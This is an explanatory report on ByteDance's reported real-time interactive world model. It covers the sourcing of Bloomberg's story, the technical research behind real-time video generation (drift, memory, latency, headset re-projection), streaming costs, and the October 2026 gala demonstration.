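# Live streams, games and dramas as uses for ByteDance's real-time spatial video model

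## What Bloomberg reported and where ByteDance could use it

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns the video apps Douyin and TikTok, also develops Seedance, a family of AI models that generate video from text, images and other material. On 7 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was preparing a different kind of model that would generate virtual worlds in real time and let people act inside them. This kind of AI model, called a world model, generates an environment and predicts how it changes when someone acts in it. Bloomberg named three uses: live streams, games, and short dramas, which are serials with episodes of one to a few minutes, made mostly for phones.

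ByteDance had not released the model by early December 2026, and most of what the public knows about it still comes from the Bloomberg story. In October, a video creator showed what looks like an early version. On 2 December, the company launched Seedance Space, which turns a sentence into immersive video, according to 李's (2026) National Business Daily report, *字节跳动发布沉浸视频生成模型Seedance Space*.

### The claims and their sources

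Bloomberg's sources were people familiar with the matter who asked not to be named. *ByteDance is preparing a real-time spatial video model under Zhang Yiming* (Constantin, 2026), on the technology site The Next Web, is the fullest English account of Bloomberg's story. A Chinese account, *字节跳动新AI模型曝光* (凤凰网科技, 2026), from the technology desk of the news portal ifeng, is more detailed.

According to both, the model is based on Seedance and would let users create interactive worlds for live streams, short dramas and games. It would also generate worlds that respond to the voice and movements of people wearing headsets from Pico, a company that ByteDance bought in 2021. These claims are a little hard to reconcile, because people mostly watch live streams and short dramas on phones, where they type and tap rather than speak and move. Bloomberg's sources may have meant one model for both phones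 and headsets, or a headset project that ByteDance hopes to bring to phones later.

According to 凤凰网科技, the technical figures come from a single person, who told Bloomberg that the model generates video on demand at 20 frames (images) per second, with a delay of about 0.05 seconds. Later articles repeat the figures without adding a second source. Three months on, *15999的新PICO，装得下字节的新“世界”吗？* (2026), from 字母榜, a Chinese outlet that covers technology companies, still credited them to press reports.

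Cloud data centres would generate the video and send it to the device. TechNode (2026) said future headsets were therefore expected to need less powerful hardware and could cost less. However, Pico's newest headset, the Space Pro, which launched on 2 December, has a list price of 15,999 yuan. 字母榜 calculated that this is more than three times the price of the previous model.

Bloomberg's sources also said that Zhang Yiming, the ByteDance founder who stepped down as chief executive in 2021, was personally overseeing the work, coordinating the business units and directing AI resources and computing power to it. They said the model could launch as early as October, though one warned that the date was not final and the plans could change. October passed without a release. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) relayed a filmmaker's post about the next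 Seedance version, but ByteDance has not announced that version's release date or capabilities, and nothing so far links it to the real-time model.

A ByteDance spokesperson did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, and The Next Web had not verified the story independently. A short item published on 8 September by the newspaper STAR Market Daily, available as 财联社's *字节跳动将推出实时空间视频生成AI模型* (2026), adds little confirmation. It presents the news as its own reporter's finding but cites no sources and gives no figures, and its key sentence matches almost word for word the one 凤凰网科技 had used to relay Bloomberg's story the evening before.

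李 (2026) wrote in *OpenAI、Google、腾讯已兵临城下，世界模型* (National Business Daily, 9 September) that some insiders called part of the rumours untrue. 李 did not specify which part, so the denial could concern anything from Zhang's role to the October date.

### What 36Kr had reported in June

Reporting from before September better supports the existence of such a project. In June, the Chinese business outlet 36Kr described ByteDance's work on world models, citing its own unnamed sources. *ByteDance sets four AI priorities for 2026*, by Cheng, gives that reporting in English. World models were the first priority. The others were coding, keeping Seedance among the best video models in the world, and earning money from Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot.

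World models also had the largest training data budget of any type of model at the company. 36Kr's sources put it at an eight-figure sum in yuan for 2026, or about $1.5 million to $15 million, excluding computing. One data supplier estimated that ByteDance was spending three to four times as much on such data as other companies.

ByteDance had started late. Zhou Chang joined from Alibaba in 2024 and began leading research on world models that year, but the company thought the technical routes and commercial uses were unclear and that leading in video models was more urgent. In 2025 it set up a small research effort on vision-language-action models, which combine vision, language and action planning, mainly to control robots. Two teams worked on this, one mostly with simulated data and the other with natural data. After the Lunar New Year of 2026, Seed, ByteDance's AI research division, merged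 the two teams under Zhou. It also created a separate group under Fan Haoqi, a former Meta researcher, to simulate three-dimensional worlds for entertainment and games.

It is unclear which of these people are building the model in the Bloomberg story. Its purpose fits Fan's group, but its base in Seedance fits a different line of work that Cheng also described. The Seedance team was pursuing "dynamic generation", in which users give instructions to change a video's content and plot while it is being generated. Zhang's coordination across units may mean that the two efforts have combined, but no source establishes that. 字母榜's *通往AGI之路，字节要同时修两条* (2026) credits Seedance with already having some of a world model's abilities. That claim goes beyond the evidence, because 36Kr described dynamic generation as a research aim, not a working capability.

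Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed, wanted to release at least one world model by the end of 2026, with Google's Genie 3 as the benchmark, and repeatedly said in internal meetings that the work was falling short. A member of Seed told 36Kr that ByteDance's world models were about 10% behind the world's best in internal tests in early 2026. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the tests measured. A 10% gap in picture quality would hardly matter to a viewer, while the same gap in keeping objects in place might ruin a game. 字母榜 suggested that the slow progress may explain why Zhang stepped in, which is plausible but a guess.

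### A viewer asks for rain

Suppose someone watching a street scene asks for rain. An ordinary video model responds by generating a new clip. Seedance 2.5, which ByteDance released on 31 July 2026, generates up to 30 seconds in one pass, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). The user can extend the clip in further rounds or edit a chosen stretch of it. Either way, the viewer has to wait for a finished recording, and stepping under an awning would take another request and another clip.

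With a world model, rain can start falling on a street already on screen, and a viewer who steps under an awning stays dry. 字母榜's *“世界”等待张一鸣* (2026) distinguishes generating a piece of content from simulating the consequences of an action. If a user presses a key to turn a character left, the model has to work out how the camera, people and objects should change, and show the result immediately. It must therefore generate video in real time, as fast as the viewer watches it, so that the next moment can depend on what the viewer has just done.

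The model also has to keep track of things that are out of view. If the viewer turns to look into a shop window and turns back ten seconds later, the pavement should still be wet and the red car should still be at the kerb. The record of what exists, where it is and what has happened is called the world state. A conventional game stores it explicitly, as data that the program can look up. A model that generates only images has to carry the same information forward from the images it has already made, or from some added memory.

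When that fails, the video drifts, meaning that objects, places and people gradually change or decay as generation continues. The car turns brown and the awning loses a pole. 字母榜 reported that Google has acknowledged that its Genie 4, released in late October, still drifts in long sessions and after many complicated changes.

Video models have no explicit record of the world. 李 quoted Tan Dai, the president of ByteDance's cloud business, on why to start from one anyway. Tan said that video generation requires few assumptions about the data and that an enormous amount of video already exists to learn from. 李 also cited a reason to doubt what models learn from that video. In July, researchers at Nanyang Technological University found in a test that even the best video models relied on surface visual patterns and had no stable model of physical states. Rain generated this way would look right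 in any single image, but the puddles might be gone a minute later.

### How fast is 20 frames a second?

Frame rate is the number of images a system shows or generates each second. Latency is the delay between a user's action and the first image that reflects it. A system that prepares its images in long batches could generate 60 a second and still take a full second to react.

The latency that Bloomberg's source gave may simply be the frame rate in another form. At 20 frames per second, each image stays on screen for 0.05 seconds, the same as the reported latency, and a model that makes those images one after another spends at most 0.05 seconds on each. If that is what the figure measures, it leaves out the time it takes for the viewer's command to reach the data centre and for the picture to be compressed, sent back and displayed. If those steps took another 0.05 seconds (an invented but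 plausible figure), the viewer would wait 0.1 seconds in all. If the source instead meant the viewer's total wait, the achievement would be much greater, because the model would have to finish each image in well under 0.05 seconds.

How much this matters depends on the use. Someone who types a request for rain into a live stream will hardly notice a delay of a tenth of a second, but someone dodging an obstacle in a game may. A headset is the hardest case, because the picture has to follow the wearer's head. The Space Pro refreshes its display 90 times a second and has an operating latency of 10 milliseconds, according to 智东西's *13499元！字节“豆包头显”炸场* (2026), a report from the launch. At 20 frames a second, each generated image would have to last for four or five refreshes, and the headset would have to fill the gap, for instance by shifting the last image to match the turn of the head. 字母榜 judged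 that 20 frames a second does not count as smooth and at best avoids stuttering.

### One rain for everyone, or one each

The same street could be the backdrop of a live room, the page on Douyin or TikTok where one host broadcasts and viewers comment and send paid virtual gifts. If a viewer asks for rain in a shared stream, the model generates a single video and everyone in the room sees the rain. In an individual stream, each viewer has a private copy of the street, so it rains only for the person who asked.

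At 20 frames per second, a shared stream for 10,000 people requires 20 images a second, while individual streams require 200,000. 字母榜 pointed out that moving generation to the cloud shifts the expense from the headset to the data centre, where it grows with the number of simultaneous users. This is a serious problem for individual streams but hardly affects shared ones, where an extra viewer costs about as much as in any other broadcast. However, 10,000 people sharing a stream can't all control the weather, so someone has to decide whose request counts.

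Live streams suit the shared form because watching together is much of their appeal. Games mostly need the individual form. Short dramas could use either form, since an audience might vote on a turn in the plot, or each viewer might take a separate path through it.

### The businesses that would take part

ByteDance already owns a business for nearly every step between the model and its audience. In October, 字母榜 assigned roles to most of them. The rows for Hongguo and for games in the table below are inferred from the uses Bloomberg named, since neither Bloomberg's sources nor 字母榜 linked the model to a particular drama app or studio.

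| Business | What it is | Part it could play |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | AI research division, maker of Seedance | Builds the model that generates the worlds |
| Volcano Engine | Cloud computing business | Runs the model and sends video to devices |
| Jianying and Jimeng | A video editor and an AI tool for making images and video | Let creators set up worlds without specialist skills |
| Douyin and TikTok | Short-video apps with live rooms | Host the live streams and bring in the audience |
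| Hongguo | Short-drama app | Shows dramas that viewers can influence |
| Game studios and mini-games | Full-scale games, and small ones that run inside apps such as Douyin | Put generated worlds to use in play |
| Pico | Headset maker | Lets people enter a world and steer it by voice and movement |

ByteDance already has a way to get ordinary video models to creators. When Seedance 2.5 came out, 第一财经's *字节跳动发布新一代视频创作模型Seedance 2.5* (2026) listed Jimeng and the professional version of Doubao among the first places to offer it, and said outside developers would get access later through Volcano Engine. A real-time model could reach creators the same way. The route to viewers is less ready, because an app that plays finished videos only has to send them out, while an interactive app must also send each viewer's actions back to the model without delay.

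### The flywheel

Citing Bloomberg's sources, Hayden (2026) reported in *TikTok Parent Reportedly Building AI Model to Rival Google’s Genie*, on the virtual-reality site Road to VR, that ByteDance hopes the model will act as a "flywheel" for its companies, including TikTok and Pico. A flywheel here means a loop in which growth in one business drives growth in the next. Zhang reportedly sees the model as the link between ByteDance's AI models and cloud and its content platforms and headsets.

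In rough outline, the loop would start with creators setting up worlds with Jianying or Jimeng. Volcano Engine would run the worlds, and Douyin would bring people to them. Users' activity there would give Seed data for a better model, and their spending would pay for the computing. Better worlds would attract more creators, and Pico would gain something to show on its headsets.

Pico certainly needs it. Li Xiaokai, who runs the business, told 智东西 that the industry's five challenges are content, content, content, comfort and cost. But Pico is also the smallest part of the loop, with two million individual users worldwide after ten years and ten headsets, so the loop can only grow quickly if phones drive it.

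ByteDance's data give it an advantage, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems. Guo Tao, an investor and AI specialist whom 李 interviewed, agreed that the company's store of video and user behaviour would help to train a world model. But Guo added that ByteDance lacks data on physical interaction from robots and virtual reality, is relatively weak in physical simulation, and cannot simply convert its short videos to 3D. Records of which videos people skip don't show, for example, what happens when someone picks up a cup. Guo expected world models to need three to five years before they are ready for large-scale use. That is one person's estimate, but it is much later than a launch in October.

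The wheel also depends on creators. 字母榜 argued that an endless world is still only a space if it has no goal, characters, conflict or rhythm, and that people will have to design the opening situation, the relationships and the rules. That seems right, and it favours ByteDance, which already has so many creators on its apps. It is unclear what those creators would earn. After the Space Pro launch, 字母榜 noted that the Pico team had not explained how it would share revenue with them.

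ByteDance would also have to pay for the computing. 字母榜 observed in September that language models have established ways of charging both companies and consumers, whereas income from world models remains distant. ByteDance has just raised a loan of $29.6 billion, so it can afford to wait for a while. But the economics would differ from those of its existing business. 字母榜 described the change as a move from recommending the next item to generating the next second. A recommended video already exists, and Douyin can show the same file to millions of people at little extra cost. In an individual stream, ByteDance would pay to generate every second for one person, whether or not that person kept watching.

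## How a video model is made to respond in real time: ByteDance's 2025 research model

ByteDance has not explained how its reported real-time model works. In June 2025, however, researchers at Seed published *Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for turning an ordinary video model into one that responds while it runs. The resulting research model, also known as Seaweed-APT2, generates 24 frames per second and takes new commands several times a second. Nobody has said that the reported product uses this method, and the field has advanced since. But the paper gives exact figures for speed, delay and hardware, and describes what the model couldn't do.

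### Why a finished clip can't react

Most video models use diffusion. The model starts with random noise and runs it through a neural network repeatedly, often dozens of times, removing some of the noise on each pass until it has a video. It works on the whole clip at once, and every frame can influence every other frame, including earlier ones. If a car is going to turn left at the end of a five-second clip, the model can slow it down near the beginning.

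This keeps motion coherent, but it rules out interaction. The model finishes all the frames together, so the viewer can't watch the start of a clip while the model works on the end. If a viewer asks for rain two seconds into a five-second clip, the last three seconds have already been generated.

Diffusion is also slow. *Helios* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Wan2.1, an open video model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), needs roughly 50 minutes on one Nvidia A100 chip to make a good five-second video. That is about 600 times too slow for real time. Newer chips and shortcuts make generation much faster, but if a model makes whole clips, the user still has to wait for each one.

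Some earlier systems generated video in short chunks instead. Lin and colleagues compared their model with one of these, CausVid, which makes 16 frames at a time in four passes. On a single Nvidia H100 chip, CausVid took 1.3 seconds to react and produced 9.4 frames per second, which is far too slow for steering.

### One short step at a time

Lin and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model and changed it so that each frame could use information only from itself and earlier frames. A command can therefore still affect any frame the model has not yet generated. Researchers call this kind of generation autoregressive because each result becomes an input for the next step.

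The model works on video that a separate network has compressed by a factor of eight in height and width and four in time, so each compressed frame unpacks into four ordinary ones. At each step, the model takes in the compressed frame it has just made, the text prompt, fresh noise and the user's latest command, and produces the next compressed frame. At 24 frames per second, that makes six steps a second. If the user presses a key to turn left, the view starts turning at the next step.

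Each new frame has to fit the ones before it. Reprocessing all the earlier frames at every step would take longer and longer, so the model stores the intermediate results it has already computed in a key-value cache and reuses them. The cache can't grow forever, so it covers only the text prompt, the first frame and the 30 most recent compressed frames, which is five seconds of video. A step therefore takes about as long after a minute as after ten seconds.

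If the viewer in the earlier street example looks into a shop for ten seconds, the frames that showed the red car will have dropped out of the model's five-second window by the time the viewer turns back. Some trace of the car may survive, because later frames drew on those frames, but the model no longer has a direct record of it. At the higher of the model's two resolutions, the window is only half as long.

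### From dozens of passes to one

At six steps a second, each step must finish within a sixth of a second. Lin and colleagues reduced each step to a single pass through the model.

Generating the next moment of video in a single pass is difficult because it usually has several plausible versions. A pedestrian at the kerb, for example, might step left or right. A network that learns to minimise its average error in one guess tends to blend the two, which blurs the picture. Diffusion avoids this by settling the details gradually over many passes. Lin and colleagues first used consistency distillation, which teaches a model to jump straight to the result of many passes. The pictures were blurry, but this gave them a starting point for the next stage.

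That stage was adversarial training, which adds a second network called a discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell real videos from generated ones and scores how real each frame seems, while the video model, or generator, learns to produce frames that score higher. A pedestrian smeared across both directions looks like nothing in a real video and scores worse than one stepping clearly either way, so training pushes the generator to pick one direction.

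Let *d* be the discriminator's score for a generated video minus its score for a real one. Training adjusts the generator to increase −log(1 + e^(−*d*)), which rises as *d* rises, and adjusts the discriminator to increase −log(1 + e^*d*), which rises as *d* falls. The generated video improves as the discriminator gets harder to fool. A further penalty keeps training stable by discouraging sharp changes in the discriminator's score when the researchers add a little noise to a video.

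On one H100 chip, the finished model generated 24.8 frames per second at 736 × 416 pixels, with a latency of 0.16 seconds. At 1280 × 720, which has about three times as many pixels, it needed eight H100s to reach 24.2 frames per second, with a latency of 0.17 seconds. The lower resolution would look soft on a phone and poor in a headset, where the image fills much of the wearer's view.

Training took little compute by the standards of large AI models. It used 256 H100s for about a week, or roughly 43,000 chip-hours, not counting the training of the original video model. Training costs would be unlikely to stop ByteDance from adapting Seedance in the same way, even for a much larger model.

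### Learning from its own mistakes

A video model normally learns to predict the next frame from real frames. When it runs, though, it has to continue from frames it made itself, which are slightly wrong. These errors can build up, which is one way that drift begins. If the model makes an awning slightly too dark, the next step starts from that dark awning and may darken it further, until after a few hundred steps the awning is black.

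Lin and colleagues therefore trained the model on its own output, a method they call student forcing. The model received one real frame and generated everything after that from its own results, as it would in use, while the discriminator judged the whole sequence. When they ran the adversarial stage with real past frames instead, the video began to drift within a few frames. They suspect that training on real past data works for language models because those models choose from a fixed set of words, so a slight inaccuracy often still produces the right word. Image values are continuous, so every small error carries over. Nvidia's researchers used a similar approach in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a generated driving simulator.

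A model that has to stay stable for a minute should ideally learn from unbroken minute-long shots, but the average shot in most training collections lasts eight seconds. Lin and colleagues instead had the generator produce videos of up to about a minute and gave the discriminator segments of up to ten seconds, with a second of overlap. This was possible because the discriminator only has to assess whether a segment looks real and doesn't need a real version of the same scene for comparison.

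In tests on one-minute videos, a model trained for that length scored higher than one trained for 10-second videos, both for quality over time (89.8 against 85.9) and for the quality of individual frames (62.2 against 57.9). A model trained for 20-second videos scored higher still on individual frames, at 65.7. Training for the full minute seems to have made motion steadier, with some loss of picture quality.

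The discriminator judges the video in segments, so it can also miss slow changes. If the red car turns brown over forty seconds, every ten-second segment can still look real. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that the model can have trouble keeping its subject and scene the same, and attributed this to both the segments and the short window of stored frames. A visible defect can also persist for a long time, because the discriminator rewards continuity. The researchers tested the model mainly on one-minute videos. It could still produce five-minute videos, but they had artefacts.

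One minute would be enough for a scene in a short drama. Live streams run for hours.

### Posing a person and moving a camera

Lin and colleagues trained two separate versions of the model to test whether users could steer it. One animates a person, starting with a picture of them and receiving a body pose for each new frame. The researchers measured how far the joints in the generated video were from their positions in the poses. The average distance was 2.74, compared with 2.14 for OmniHuman-1, a ByteDance model that does not run in real time, and between 3.12 and 9.31 for four other systems. Picture quality ranked second or third of the six.

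The other version moves a camera through a scene. For each frame, it receives the change in the camera's position and direction since the previous frame, which keeps the numbers small however far the camera travels. Lin and colleagues compared it with CameraCtrl II, an earlier system by some of the same researchers. The new model put the camera closer to the requested position, with an error of 0.119 against 0.153 for CameraCtrl II, and kept the scene's appearance slightly more consistent.

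The new model did worse than CameraCtrl II on geometry. Software that reconstructs a camera's path from a video succeeded on 81% of the new model's videos and 89% of CameraCtrl II's. The software fails when the parts of a scene don't fit together as a solid space, so its success rate is a rough measure of how often a model generates a consistent 3D scene. A game would still be hard to play if about one in five of its scenes were inconsistent.

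Both tests covered only movement. A host could drive a generated character, or a viewer could explore a street, but Lin and colleagues didn't test whether someone could open a door, pick up an umbrella or make it rain halfway through. Those commands change the generated world, so the model would have to show the change and keep it in later frames.

### Longer videos, but not much longer memories

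Researchers with ties to ByteDance have since made a lot of progress on drift. In December 2025, *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) described a way to train without the discriminator. The method damages earlier frames during training in the way the model's own errors would, so the model learns to continue from imperfect frames. The results were about as good as those of rival methods that learn from a larger teacher model, and more consistent on longer videos. Three of the paper's authors also worked on the June 2025 model.

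Yuan and colleagues, from Peking University and ByteDance among others, took a similar route in March 2026. They sorted drift into three types and found a remedy for each:

- The model gets confused when a video runs past the lengths it saw in training, because the frames carry position numbers it has never met. Yuan and colleagues number frames relative to the current moment, so the numbers never grow.
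- Colours shift as the video goes on. The model always keeps the first frame in view as a reference.
- Blur and noise build up. During training, the researchers randomly change the exposure of past frames, add noise to them or blur them, so that the model learns not to copy such faults.

Yuan and colleagues therefore disagree with Lin and colleagues, who had argued that adding noise in training doesn't fix the underlying mismatch and that a model has to practise on its own output. Yuan and colleagues replied, in effect, that such practice takes a lot of computation and keeps a model stable only up to about the length of video it practised on. Their model, Helios, stayed stable for minute-long videos without it. The 2025 experiment showed that training on clean real frames fails badly, but it did not compare student forcing with training on frames damaged in the more realistic ways that came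 later. Having a model practise on its own output now looks like one of several good solutions.

Helios is also much larger, with 14 billion parameters. It runs at 19.5 frames per second on one H100, partly because it needs three passes where the original model needed 50. Bloomberg's source gave almost exactly the same frame rate for ByteDance's unreleased model. The match may well be a coincidence, since many research models now run at about this speed, but it makes the reported figure easy to believe.

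Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to generate longer videos in *LoL*, a project of the University of California, Los Angeles, and ByteDance Seed. Many models permanently store their opening frames, which steadies the video but also causes the scene to suddenly snap back to the beginning. In the two models they studied, this happened at the same points every time, the first after about 33 seconds.

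They traced it to the way models keep track of time. A common method gives each frame a set of angles that turn at different speeds, like the hands of a clock with many hands. The model judges how far apart two frames are by comparing their hands. At certain moments, many of the hands line up again with those of the opening frames, and the model treats the present as if it were the start. For a gap of Δ frames and *K* hands turning at speeds ω₁ to ω*ₖ*, Cui and colleagues measured the alignment as

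C(Δ) = |(1/*K*) Σ e^(*i*ωΔ)|,

where the sum runs over all the hands and a value of 1 means that they line up perfectly. The snapping back occurred almost exactly where C reached a local peak.

The remedy, which needed no retraining, was to run the clocks at slightly different speeds in different parts of the network so that they no longer line up. In LongLive, one of the models, the worst snap back fell from 73 to 17 on the researchers' scale, with no loss of motion. They then generated a continuous 12-hour video, long enough for almost any live stream. However, the model that produced it was small, with 1.3 billion parameters, and Cui and colleagues left support for control signals to future work.

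They also said that long-term memory remained difficult. This is a separate problem from drift, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. If a street still looks like a street after 12 hours, the video hasn't drifted much, even if every shop the viewer passed has been replaced. Helios improves memory somewhat by storing older frames in a more compressed form, which lets it use frames from further back without extra computation. The compressed frames might preserve a red car but not its number plate.

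Other groups' results from 2026 show the same split. *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (2026) introduced a model that runs at 1280 × 720 and 60 frames per second for as long as the user likes, but it usually generates a place anew when the user returns after that place has left its storage. In *WorldRoamBench* (2026), a test of 12 world models, the average memory score fell from 65 in short sessions to 41 in long ones, while the models' ability to follow commands held fairly steady. In a long game, a character might therefore still respond to the player's commands while the town around it keeps changing.

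Some attempts to fix this are promising. *ReWorld* (2026), from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), keeps a store of fixed size and could still recreate its starting view after a 64-second trip out and back. In *World-T3* (2026), the model writes what it has seen into a dedicated set of parameters while it runs. On a test of returning to earlier places, this raised the similarity between the original and revisited views from 13.5 to 18.3 decibels, which means the typical pixel was off by roughly 12% of the full brightness range instead of 21%. A viewer would probably recognise the street, but details such as a poster in a window might have changed.

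A ByteDance model built on late-2026 methods could plausibly run all evening, but it is much less certain that it would retain information from the start of the evening.

### Twenty images a second in a headset

In a headset, timing is a problem immediately, whereas memory takes a while to fail. At the reported frame rate, the model would produce a new image every 50 milliseconds, but the Space Pro's display must show an image every 11.1 milliseconds.

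If the wearer turns right at 100 degrees a second, a brisk but ordinary speed, the head moves 5 degrees in the 50 milliseconds between images. If the headset held each image until the next one arrived, the street would move with the head for those 5 degrees and then jump back, 20 times a second, which would soon make many people feel sick.

Headsets deal with this by re-projection. Just before each refresh, sensors measure which way the head is facing. The headset compares that with the direction the model used for its last image, then shifts and warps the image to make up the difference. If the head has turned 1.1 degrees to the right, the image moves left by the same angle, so the street seems to stay still. The headset can do this in a millisecond or two without contacting the data centre.

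Re-projection works well when the wearer turns their head, but less well for almost everything else. If the wearer leans to one side, a nearby lamp post should shift more than the building behind it, and part of the building that was hidden should come into view. A flat image doesn't contain the distances or the hidden part of the building needed to show this. Cyclists' positions still update only 20 times a second, even if the view of the street turns smoothly. Re-projection also can't make rain appear any sooner, because only the model can generate it.

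It also needs spare picture at the edges, or the wearer would see a black strip there when turning their head. If the reported latency of 0.05 seconds covers the whole trip from the headset to the data centre and back, an image is 50 milliseconds old when it first appears and almost 100 when the next one replaces it. A head turning at 100 degrees a second has moved nearly 10 degrees by then, so the model must have generated at least that much extra picture on the side the wearer turns towards. If the network, compression and display add another 50 milliseconds, the margin grows to nearly 15 degrees.

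The 2025 paper makes it more likely that the latency figure from Bloomberg's source excludes network delay. The research model made four frames per step at 24.8 frames per second, so each step took 4 ÷ 24.8, or 0.16 seconds. At the higher resolution, each step took 4 ÷ 24.2, or 0.17 seconds. Both results match the latencies that Lin and colleagues reported. Their latency appears to be the computing time for one step, and Bloomberg's source may have used the term in the same way.

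Commands also usually arrive partway through a step. In the 2025 model, such a command had to wait for that step and then the next one to finish, so the delay was between 0.16 and 0.32 seconds, or 0.24 on average, before adding time for the network and display. A model that made one frame every 0.05 seconds would average 0.075 seconds. Adding the same assumed 0.05 seconds for the network and display brings its total to 0.125 seconds, compared with 0.1 if every command arrived just as a step began.

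Making single frames this quickly would be an advance on the 2025 design. A model that still produced four frames at a time would have to finish all four within 0.05 seconds, four times faster than the video plays.

### What an hour costs

The cost of a generated world depends on how many chips it needs, what they cost and how many people share the result:

**cost per person-hour = chips per stream × price per chip-hour ÷ people sharing the stream**

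One chip per stream is a reasonable assumption for late 2026. *World-T3* ran at 20.6 frames per second and 1280 × 704 pixels on a single Nvidia B200, a newer chip than the H100. *Any Forcing* (2026) reached 21 to 25 frames per second on one H100 with a single pass per step. A headset would need more computing power, because each eye gets its own image and the images need wide margins.

The best available guide to the price is what a customer pays for a finished stream. In *形界智能*, the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (2026) profiled a start-up of that name in August. The start-up charges 0.01 yuan a second for its real-time model Rise, or 36 yuan (about $5) an hour. The profile is admiring, and a young company may sell below cost to win customers. ByteDance, which runs its own data centres, may also pay less. The example below assumes that 36 yuan is the price of one chip for one hour, but the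 ratios between the rows don't depend on this assumption.

| Who is watching or playing | Streams | Total per hour | Per person-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player with an individual stream | 1 | 36 yuan | 36 yuan |
| 1,000 viewers of one shared stream | 1 | 36 yuan | 0.036 yuan |
| 1,000 viewers in ten groups, each steering its own stream | 10 | 360 yuan | 0.36 yuan |
| 1,000 viewers who each steer a separate view | 1,000 | 36,000 yuan | 36 yuan |

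In a live room, generation costs very little per viewer. One viewer's gift of a few dozen yuan would cover an hour of it, before the host and the platform take their shares. Even if the stream needed eight chips, as the 2025 model did at 1280 × 720, it would cost 288 yuan an hour, or 0.29 yuan per viewer.

Someone who plays for an hour every evening would cost 1,080 yuan a month to serve, far more than most people would pay for a game. Better software and cheaper hardware will bring that down. *ABot-World-0* (2026) describes an interactive world that runs on a single desktop graphics card, and if chips of that class were good enough, the price could fall a long way. But a player would still cost 1,000 times as much as a viewer, because nobody else shares the player's stream.

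The saving also disappears if 1,000 people visit the same world and each walks around freely. They may all see the same rain on the same street, but each from a different place, so the model has to generate 1,000 videos. An ordinary online game avoids most of this expense by keeping the world as data and letting each player's device draw its own view.

If the model generated one very wide image, viewers who only want to look around could all receive the same stream, and re-projection would let each of them face a different way. They would all have to view the scene from the same spot, and the wide image would take more computing than a narrow one, but 1,000 viewers would still share that computing. ByteDance's Seedance Space already makes immersive video, although 李 reported that the company presented it at the launch as a cheaper and faster way to produce films. A live version would suit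 a concert or a guided walk, but it wouldn't help a player who wants to move around independently.

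## What ByteDance showed in October 2026 and sold in December

On 11 October 2026, about five weeks after Bloomberg's story, ByteDance gave the first public showing of a world model it was still developing. It did so at 美好奇妙夜 (roughly "A Night of Beauty and Wonder"), an annual gala that Douyin Group makes with Beijing TV. Tim, a video maker from the studio 影视飓风, presented a segment in which a person could fly around a generated world and change it. On 2 December ByteDance began selling Seedance Space, a different product that generates immersive video for Pico's new headset and that viewers can only watch.

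### A spoon big enough to climb

The demonstration began with one typed sentence, from which the model generated a room as a tiny person would see it. *AI从「造图」卷到「造世界」* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that Tim then used a keyboard and mouse to fly through the room on a paper plane. When Tim asked for a spoon, one large enough to climb appeared. Tim then drew a door, which opened into outer space.

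This goes well beyond what ByteDance's researchers tested in 2025, when users could only pose a person or move a camera. Adding a spoon changes the world state, and climbing it is harder still because hands and feet have to touch a surface that has just appeared.

慢放 writes in *2026美好奇妙夜* (2026) that Tim chose the tiny viewpoint to show off the model's physics and real-time interaction. The viewpoint may also have made the scene easier to generate. To someone the size of a thumb, a room is as big as a landscape, so a flight can feel long even though the model has to keep only one room consistent.

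Another part of the segment was for film-makers. DoNews' *奇妙撑场，美好扩容，2026美好奇妙夜藏着什么新故事？* (2026) describes Tim planning a famous scene from the film *King of Comedy* by drawing a camera path through a virtual version of the scene. Shooting such a scene used to take more than ten camera positions. Tim also suggested uses outside entertainment, including rehearsing fire rescues and training robots.

The gala aired on Beijing TV and Douyin at the same time, and its live rooms recorded more than 230 million plays, according to TechWeb's *从舞台辅助到内容共创* (2026). The segment worked like a shared stream, with one person steering and everyone else watching the same pictures. A Douyin host could present a generated world in the same way. But Tim used a keyboard and mouse, while Bloomberg's sources had described a model for phone formats and headsets. It is not yet clear how someone would fly the plane by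 tapping a phone or turning their head.

### How much of it was live

DoNews wrote that Tim typed the description at the gala, which suggests the model was running during the show. 字母榜 later described the same sequence as a video Tim had shown. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and ByteDance hasn't said which is right. 新眸's *张一鸣的世界模型，藏不住了* (2026) relays a post by a blogger who visited 影视飓风 and watched Tim demonstrate the model. If the post is accurate, Tim had access to the model outside the gala and could have rehearsed.

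The same evening, the dancer Yang Liping performed in front of a digital peacock that moved as she did. TechWeb wrote that it followed every turn of her wrist in real time, but 慢放 explained that the production team had recorded her movements beforehand and given them to Seedance 2.5, which generated a matching peacock for the big screen. TechWeb's description of Tim's world as responding in real time is therefore weak evidence on its own.

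The peacock doesn't show that Tim's segment was prepared in the same way. Even a recording could come from a genuine session with a working model, but an editor can cut out the waiting and failed attempts, which someone planning a live stream most needs to know about.

字母榜 noted on 29 October that ByteDance had not published details of the model. Several gaps matter for the uses that Bloomberg reported:

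- **Identity.** ByteDance gave no name for the model and did not confirm that it was the one in Bloomberg's story. 新眸 and 字母榜 both connected the two, which is plausible given the timing and the abilities on show.
- **Speed.** There are no figures for frame rate, latency or resolution, or for the number of chips behind the demonstration.
- **Session length.** ByteDance has not said how long a flight could go on before the world started to drift.
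- **Memory.** DoNews, TechWeb and 慢放 all describe the segment, but none of them mentions Tim going back through the door to see whether the spoon was still there.
- **Preparation.** Nobody has said how many sentences Tim tried before one produced a good room.

It is also unclear what kind of system this was, which would matter to a game designer even if a gala audience hardly noticed. 慢放 and TechWeb described the result as a three-dimensional scene, and 慢放 mentioned a physics engine, the part of a conventional game that calculates how things fall and collide. If 慢放 meant that literally, ordinary software may have kept a record of the spoon, so it would stay where Tim put it. That would fit the ByteDance group that simulates 3D worlds for entertainment. If a descendant of Seedance generated every frame, the spoon would last only as long as it stayed in the model's memory.

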